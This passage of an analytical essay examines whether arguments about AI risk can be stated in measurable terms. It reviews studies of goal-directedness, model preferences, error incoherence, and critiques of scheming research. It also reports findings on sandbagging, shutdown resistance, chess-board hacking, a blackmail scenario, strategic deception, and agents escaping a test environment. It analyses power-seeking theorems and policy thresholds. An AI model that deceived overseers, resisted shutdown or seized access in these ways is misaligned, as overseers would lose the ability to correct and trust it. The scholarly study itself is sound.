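Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the top two seemed slightly less than fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was too small to be certain. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers, so they were less goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on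 all four tasks.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. The length of the conversation does not seem to be the main cause. The Gemini models usually did better than on the full task when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but its score remained far below what was attainable.

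The estimate depends on the accuracy of the separate tests. If the first model in the example also held back in those tests, and its attainable score appeared to be 7 instead of 10, its estimated goal-directedness would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 even if it did the task the same way. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible but hard to check independently.

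A bigger limitation for the risk argument is that the formula measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity quite effectively. A system that worked hard towards a hidden goal of its own could also get a low score.

### Probing for a goal inside a model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model behaves and examines what happens inside it. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal workings anyone can inspect, and had it find its way through grids of between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, including the walls and the goal square, and chose one step at a time.

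The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but someone who saw only these runs might conclude that it wanted keys.

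The researchers looked inside the model with probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input). The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. It rarely missed the goal square but often labelled its neighbours as the goal too. Its best guess for the goal's location was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

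Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. Using activations from just after the model had finished its written reasoning, it got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. With activations from before the reasoning, accuracy on the first move was only 42%, but predictions of longer sequences were better, and all of the first five moves were correct 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because a path across a grid often repeats the same move.

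Arghal and colleagues also checked the model's mistakes against the blurred map they had recovered. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the recovered map had been accurate. They conclude that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. But the 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some mistakes would count as right even on an unrelated map. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the true grid better than they fitted the recovered map. The fit to the recovered maps improved when the researchers allowed several possible locations for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

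These results do not identify a goal. The probes recovered the position of the goal square and a rough plan for the next few moves, but the prompt had already given the model the square's position and the instruction to go there. A model told to avoid the square would presumably also have to track its position, so a system with a different goal might need the same information.

Better evidence would come from changing the internal map and seeing the behaviour change with it. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a version of the grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing a single layer's activations at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes may therefore have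 read information that the model does not use at those points, and Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the map causes the behaviour.

### Consistent preferences

A model might also have preferences that nobody put in the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model would choose each outcome.

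They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the first 84% of the time. The formula largely avoids the triviality problem because each outcome has to keep the same utility in every comparison, so a model with inconsistent preferences would fit it badly.

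Larger models fitted it better and less often had circular preferences, like the ones Grace's system has about apples and pears. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. The largest models had them in fewer than 1% of sets. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

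Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this ratio rather than asking for it directly. They fitted a curve for each country, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, and compared the curves. Such ratios are sensitive to small errors. If two curves have the same slope, halving the distance between them reduces a ratio of 10 to about 3.2.

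Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This resembles premise 5, that a system will try to keep its goals. Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and reject the view that models merely repeat opinions from their training data. The consistency of the models' answers is evidence against the idea that they are random, but it doesn't show that the models want anything. A language model that compared cities by population would also give consistent answers, and a larger model would give more consistent ones, without wanting any city to be large. Mazeika and colleagues also used the same method to estimate the utilities of American politicians by having a model imitate them, so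 a set of preferences can belong to a role that a model is playing.

The experiment also compares models' answers mostly with other answers. The painting question is less artificial than a choice between A and B, but the model's answer is still only the name of a painting. Jung and colleagues found that models' scores on moral tests did not match their behaviour in realistic tasks, so these answers may not predict behaviour either. Supporting premise 2 would require evidence that these utilities predict what models do when they can act, including when their instructions favour something else.

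### Consistent and random errors

If a model often fails to do what people want, its failures might follow a pattern, as they would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or they might be random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer twice:

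| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 9 and 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 7 and 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The second model makes half as much error as the first, yet is far more incoherent, because most of its remaining error is random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Qwen3 model, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led the models to reason for longer. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was about the same.

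Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or increased, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

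They predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Random errors are also easier to reduce than bias. Averaging four independent answers from the second model in the table would cut its variance from 4 to 1 and its total error from 5 to 2, while the bias would stay the same. But averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

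Results on these tasks are weak evidence of misaligned goals. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably has a fact wrong, and this bias isn't evidence about its goals. Variance doesn't rule out a goal either, since a chess player who always wants to win may play a different opening each time.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their experiments. They believe the training objective in their tasks was close to what people wanted, and they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Premise 4 of the risk argument is about that situation, so the experiments did not test the case that worries people most.

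### The comparison with ape language

Other researchers have looked directly for models that act against their developers' wishes. They use the word "scheming" for "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper's writers all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

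The ape experiments seemed successful at first. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee named Washoe 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would interpret for wild apes. Then Terrace recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. He seemed to have learned that signing more or less at random would eventually get him what he wanted. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

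Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the research on scheming. The first is that the research depends too much on anecdotes. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. People who repeat this story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.

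Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a proper control condition. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This shows that models follow instructions, which was already known. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which may simply be bad moves.

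Their third complaint is that nobody has a clear theory of what would count as scheming. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down. If it keeps working, they report that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a harmless conflict, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert alongside information that another is better. Suppose a model ignored the shutdown instruction in 20% of runs. If it also ignored the dessert instruction in 20% of runs, the shutdown result would be evidence of confusion between instructions. If it ignored the dessert instruction in only 2% of runs, shutdown itself would seem to matter.

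Finally, they object to words such as "pretend", "know" and "willing" when the results do not justify them. A model that can tell whether a transcript comes from a test may not know that it is being tested itself. They compare language models to actors, who can play gangsters convincingly without behaving like them offstage.

The comparison with actors helps interpret the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured, but it is less reassuring when a model can take actions. A model playing a saboteur may have access to a real server, while an actor has only a prop gun. The demand for controls is the stronger part of the critique, and some of the work on goals already meets it. Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, and Arghal and colleagues compared their maze with an identical one that had no key. Everitt and colleagues still describe models as "motivated" and suggest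 that some may get "impatient", though their measurements don't establish either.

Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

### A review of the evidence on loss of control

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a systematic attempt to grade such experiments. They selected 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

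If a study failed badly on any of the three counts, they called its evidence "speculative". If it mostly needed caution, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the result. "Highly" required mostly reasonable scores. They then combined the verdicts for each property and checked how a stricter or more lenient scorer might have changed them:

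| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter scorer | More lenient scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
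| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

A system shows goal misgeneralisation when it pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in use. It shows reward hacking when it exploits a flaw in its reward, and situational awareness when it knows and uses facts about itself and its circumstances.

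Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They stress that this describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception has the broadest support and is the only property that stays weakly plausible under stricter scoring. No study earned a "reasonable" score for how well its results would hold in real use. The only study to reach a "highly" verdict found evidence against situational awareness.

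The assessments are less independent than the table suggests, because some studies count towards several properties. One study tested 16 models in invented scenarios, some of which gave a model the chance to blackmail an employee, and it counts towards agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. The rules for combining verdicts can also give a property a higher rating partly because it has been studied less. Goal misgeneralisation is rated weakly plausible on the basis of a single study, while autonomous replication is rated only speculative because its two studies disagree.

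Self-preservation comes closest to premise 5. In the blackmail study, a model could protect its goal only through harmful action, so it may have been solving the problem it was given. In the other study, models behaved differently when given explicit information that further training would change their values, but the difference was much smaller when the researchers removed that information. Uuk and colleagues conclude that neither study can distinguish self-preservation as a means to an end from simpler patterns of behavior triggered by the scenarios. Most of the review covers what models can do, because there is little research on what they tend to do.

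Three of the six authors, including everyone who did the scoring, list the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as an affiliation. That is a reason to check their judgements, and they published every score so that others can. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results. They argue that this selection makes their cautious verdict more convincing. It does support their view that the evidence is weak, but it also makes the mostly positive results less informative.

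The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, more than a year before it appeared, and newer systems may behave differently. More realistic tests may not be possible for the most dangerous abilities, because responsible researchers will not, for example, give a system a real opportunity to copy itself across the internet.

Real incidents provide a different kind of evidence. In August 2026, METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody had set up the incident to distinguish one goal from another, so the investigators had to infer the agents' goals from records. An agent looking for the answers to a test and one looking for its scoring method may enter the same server in the same way, and an agent's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it acted.

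## Risk arguments restated in narrower, measurable terms

Some defenders of the risk argument have tried to avoid the terms "intelligence" and "goals", or to split them into parts that are easier to check. Regulators and AI companies also use substitutes, such as the computing power used to train a model. A useful substitute would work like a dose in toxicology. People could measure it before any harm occurs, and they would know how the harm depends on it.

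### Carlsmith's three properties

Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most detailed restatements while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says that very little in his argument rests on the word "intelligence", which he uses as shorthand for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. The argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

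- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

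Carlsmith's argument has six premises. By 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build such systems, and people will have strong incentives to do so. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use. Some systems will then seek power and cause, for example, more than a trillion dollars of damage. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential. In 2021 Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and all six being true a probability of about 5%. A year later he had raised the second figure to more than 10%.

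Advanced capability is the easiest of the three properties to measure. A tester can compare a system with the best hackers or engineers one task at a time, without deciding how much each task should count. Mitchell's objection that intelligence includes good sense does not apply, because a system that hacks brilliantly but lacks common sense still has advanced capability. But someone has to decide which tasks bring significant power, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the answer can change with technology and society. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. His own threshold leans toward including systems that might not be very threatening, so a regulator who used it should expect false alarms.

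Agentic planning is a narrower concept than having a goal. It excludes thermostats, forest fires and robots that twitch at random, because none of them uses a model of the world to choose what to do. It includes AlphaGo, which plans future moves. Carlsmith does not assume that a planner maximises a utility function or that its objectives are simple or constant, so he can avoid the dispute about coherence theorems.

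Carlsmith does not assume that it is easy to tell whether a system is planning. He is unsure, for example, about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Much like Dennett, he counts a system as planning if it comes close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour from its objectives and its model of the world. The word "objectives" therefore raises most of the same difficulty as "goals". Carlsmith lists confusion over these concepts among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead, but he does not think it obvious that the argument can do without them.

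Testers can measure part of strategic awareness. Carlsmith's rough criterion is that a system's models of the world would let it answer certain questions about as well as people can, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off. Testers can ask any language model these questions. But to be strategically aware, a system must also use this knowledge when it makes its own plans. Its answers can't show that it does, because a model can describe a plan, in a novel for example, without planning to carry it out.

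*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) pairs strategic awareness with a narrower claim, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The narrower claim is easier to test, and Uuk and colleagues found weak evidence for it in systems up to mid-2025. It also describes a different property from strategic awareness, since a system could recognise every test without understanding what it would gain from controlling a power station.

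### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) keep both disputed terms, intelligence and goal-directedness, but add a third, affordances, meaning the actions open to an AI. They say that an AI's degree of agency depends on all three. A completely paralysed person has no affordances and cannot affect the world, however intelligent they are.

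Affordances help to explain how a thermostat differs from Grace's imaginary mining empire, a difference that MEG did not capture. They are also fairly easy to record. A developer can list the accounts a system can use, the websites it can reach, the money it can spend and the machines it can operate, and an independent inspector could check the list.

But such a list covers only what people have allowed the system to do. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a system confined to an isolated computer can act through the people who talk to it, and that human hackers do great damage with only an internet connection. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment in July 2026, they gained affordances that nobody had given them. A system's real affordances depend partly on its abilities, so the list gives only a minimum.

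The other two factors are harder to measure. Researchers have no agreed way to combine test scores into a level of intelligence, and their tests of goal-directedness work best when they already know which goal to look for.

Bengio and colleagues give no rule for combining the three factors into a level of danger, and the choice of rule could affect whether reducing a system's affordances makes it less dangerous. Suppose a system scores 0.9 for intelligence, 0.3 for goal-directedness and 0.8 for affordances. If danger is the product of the three scores, it is 0.216, and halving the affordances halves it to 0.108. If danger is the lowest score, it is 0.3, and halving the affordances doesn't change it.

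Under both rules, a system with a zero for any factor is safe, and Bengio and colleagues base their main proposal on a similar idea. They want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but pursues no goals. They also suggest limiting what a system knows, what it can do or how far ahead it can plan. These proposals give engineers something definite to work on, which the classic argument does not. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could supply the missing goal, turning a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it the results.

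### A mathematical definition of power

Carlsmith's argument and Bengio and colleagues' both rely on instrumental convergence for their main reason to expect systems to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of that idea. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and calculate it by averaging over many possible goals, so they do not need to know which one a system has. The power of an agent in situation s is:

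POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

The reward function R assigns a reward to each situation, and V(s) is the total reward the best policy would earn starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, and E averages over the possible reward functions.

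Suppose an agent has two moves. The first leads to an end state, where the agent stays forever. The second leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three other end states. Each end state has a reward drawn independently and at random between 0 and 1. After the first move, the agent's power is 1/2, the average of one such number. At the junction, its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

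Suppose an agent maximizes only its long-run average reward and has two possible first moves. One leads to a single end state, and the other lets the agent reach any of three others. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the second move is the right choice three times in four. Now suppose the single end state behind the first move is being switched off. Three-quarters of the possible reward functions make it best to avoid that, though nobody designed any of them to reward survival.

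The theorem does not require independent rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The first move leads to the 9 in 6 of these arrangements, and the second leads to it in 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then under certain conditions at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem does not guarantee the three-to-one ratio, which is specific to this example.

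The result applies to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A move towards the nearest ghost leads to a "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of outcomes open. For most ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes, including ones unlike the game's own scoring, the best policy avoids dying immediately.

The result depends on how the analyst describes the world. The example treats being switched off as a single end state, but a cleaning robot's goals might include the state of the room it leaves behind. Being switched off in a clean, half-clean or dirty room would then be three different outcomes. Each move would lead to three end states, and the second move would lead to the best one only half the time. MEG has a similar weakness, since its score depends on which variables the tester includes.

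The move that gives an agent more power is also not always best. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north gives the agent a power of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3. But going north-east is best for two-thirds of the reward functions, because seeking power is a detour for most of them.

### The assumption of optimal behaviour

The definition assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. As Turner and colleagues note, this seems to give everyone the power to win the lottery, because there is always a ticket that would win. Their second version of the measure uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, the agent could in principle reach five end states, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With rewards again between 0 and 1, an agent that moves at random has a power of 1/2. One that knows how to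 reach three end states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

This version is more realistic but harder to apply, because measuring a real system's power requires first finding out what it knows how to do. It can also change which action gives the agent more power. An agent with full knowledge has more power if it goes right, but one that knows only three end states has more if it goes left.

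Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Trained systems rarely behave optimally, and in most real tasks the agent can't observe all the relevant information. They expect their main conclusions to hold more generally, but they don't yet know when an agent that seeks power in their sense will take it from others. An agent that learns a new skill, for example, can gain options without anyone else losing any.

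### Useful means and catastrophic means

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis covers three claims of increasing strength:

1. Some means, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

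The risk argument depends on the third claim, but most of its defenders argue for the first. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

An invented example shows how much the third claim requires. An AI assigns a value of 10 to curing a disease. It has a 50% chance of success if it leaves people in charge and a 90% chance if it takes over, so taking over is worth an extra 0.4 × 10, or 4. If it also assigns −100 to taking power from humanity, it will not take over. With these values, it would take over only if it gave that loss less than a twenty-fifth of its proper weight, which Thorstad would call "catastrophic underweighting". Alternatively, control of the planet might let it pursue a version of its goal worth 10,000. The gain would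 then be nearly 9,000 and would outweigh the loss of 100, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping".

He agrees that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but points out that a system that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned. He thinks the known examples of learned goals going wrong are far from catastrophic and often come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. Language models understand much more than these systems. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

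That answer shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, which makes crude misreadings of an instruction less likely. But like the scores on moral tests that Jung and colleagues examined, it is weak evidence of what a system would do. Defenders of the risk argument can also reply that a catastrophe requires only a few dangerous agents, and Carlsmith says only that some systems will seek power. This is fair, but they then need evidence that companies will build one of the dangerous exceptions, which a theorem about most possible goals does not provide.

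Thorstad's distinction at least identifies a quantity to look for, namely how much weight a system gives to human control compared with its other aims. Mazeika and colleagues' method could express this as a ratio, but could not show that the ratio predicts what the model does.

### Which goals to count

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and asks what ordinary decision theory would then imply. He finds that the AI would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and leave it more options later. The last two tendencies support Bostrom, but Gallow thinks the overall case for expecting a catastrophe is weak at best.

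The first bias can work against the third, because an AI that tries to take power from people is usually taking a gamble. In the example with four end states, suppose the second move reaches the junction only half the time and otherwise destroys the agent, an outcome with its own random reward. The share of reward functions that favour the second move is now:

share = 0.5 + 0.25 × chance of success

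This gives 62.5%, down from 75% when success was certain. If the chance of success is one in ten, the share falls to 52.5%. A highly capable AI might be much more likely to succeed, so this argument too depends on how capable the system is.

In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would prevail in a particular decision. He thought critics could best object to how he spread probability over the agent's desires, and asked them which distribution they would use instead.

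The same question arises for Turner and colleagues' theorem. Turner and colleagues count all rearrangements of the rewards equally, but acknowledge that some are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to choose good ones. In the example, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour avoiding the off switch. If developers nearly always produced one of the other six, the count would be a poor guide to real systems. The theorem's relevance to them therefore depends on the distribution of goals that training actually produces. To estimate that distribution, researchers would need to identify the goals of many trained systems, which again requires a measure of goals.

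### Training compute as a dose

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is the nearest thing in AI policy to a dose, because it has a true zero and a natural unit, and developers can calculate it before they start. A common approximation for language models is:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of words or word fragments in the training data

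Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion word fragments takes about 10²⁵ operations. An outsider can roughly check this figure from the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of capacity, they will do 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The threshold is a first filter rather than a measurement of danger, since the developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change it.

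Bengio and colleagues expect existential risk to rise as developers devote more compute to AI agents, because dangerous plans require more compute and because greater capability makes a loss of control more likely and more harmful. The argument is plausible, but they have not measured how risk changes with compute. They also argue that more compute would make their Scientist AI safer. If they are right, a regulator cannot tell from the amount of compute alone whether an increase is dangerous.

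Training compute is not a reliable guide to capability either, so regulators can't depend on it to rank models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was generally more capable. OpenAI had focused more on the later stages of training, where less compute could bring a large improvement.

Better methods also make a fixed threshold less meaningful over time. If developers learned each year to get the same results with a third of the compute, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later, well below the European threshold. The total also leaves out the compute a model uses after training, when it reasons about a problem for longer or when thousands of copies work together. Compute therefore meets three of the four requirements for a hazard variable fairly well,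 but it lacks a known relation to the harm, which is what makes a dose informative.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Roughly, a model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general aim.

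This definition refers directly to a way of causing harm, so nobody has to decide whether the model is intelligent or wants anything. It also covers a criminal who uses the model as well as a model that acts on its own. But OpenAI cannot attack real power stations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold, so testers use simulations as proxies. Someone also has to judge what counts as "many" systems and as "well-defended".

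The UK AI Security Institute has built one such simulation, called a cyber range. In one exercise, a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, from first exploring it to gaining full control. Testers can easily count the completed steps, and others with the same range can repeat the exercise. The steps vary in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 is not necessarily halfway to full control. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so completing every step shows only that a model can break into a poorly defended network, which is less than OpenAI's threshold requires.

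Anthropic uses a different kind of test for AI that speeds up AI research, based on whether the pace of progress has doubled and stayed at that level. This addresses Good's feedback loop more directly than an intelligence score would. However, "twice the pace" is undefined until someone chooses a unit of progress, because different capability scales can give different answers. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy used effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, two years of progress in one would mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

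Anthropic would also have to work out how much AI contributed, which is hard if a company's research speeds up in the same year that it doubles its staff and buys far more chips. By the time a doubling in pace has proved to be sustained, the acceleration has been under way for a while. A developer can project the trend to get an earlier warning, but then the result depends on the forecast.

Nobody has measured how results on these tests relate to harm, such as how much expected damage from cyberattacks rises when a model completes 20 steps of the range instead of 10. The case for the thresholds more closely resembles Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, which rested on a chain of causes. For a cyberattack to do damage, a model must be able to find a flaw, it must have access to the target, and the defenders must fail to notice. The tests measure parts of the first link, while Molina and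 Rowland had measurements or estimates for most of theirs. Security firms could supply some of the missing data by recording how often AI-assisted attacks succeed against real networks and what those attacks cost.

Even complete figures for this chain would show only what a model can do, not whether it would use that ability against its operators, which is the question behind premises 2 and 5 of the classic argument.

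### "Super intelligence" in American policy

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes it at length, and none of the quoted text defines super intelligence. The accord also does not specify any testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor checking whether a company monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models will have to find a standard elsewhere.

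The same day, Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He said "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) says the new term, for now, means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. That definition, summarised in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so it includes spam filters. In federal documents, "super intelligence" therefore no longer distinguishes systems that exceed human abilities from those that don't.

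The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, already defines "artificial superintelligence". Roughly, a system qualifies if it can work on its own for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. A court applying this definition would have to decide what counts as an objective and which cognitive tasks to include. The bill's proposed testing programme instead uses a numerical threshold, covering systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

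## Whether a warning must wait for defined variables

Lawmakers need a definition before they can enforce a rule, but people may not need one before they issue a warning. Mitchell's remark that "we cannot even define the problem" suggests that they do. But critics who conclude that warnings about AI are unscientific must also assume that a warning is scientific only if its main terms have operational definitions. They rarely state this assumption, and the history of temperature is evidence against it.

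### How temperature became measurable

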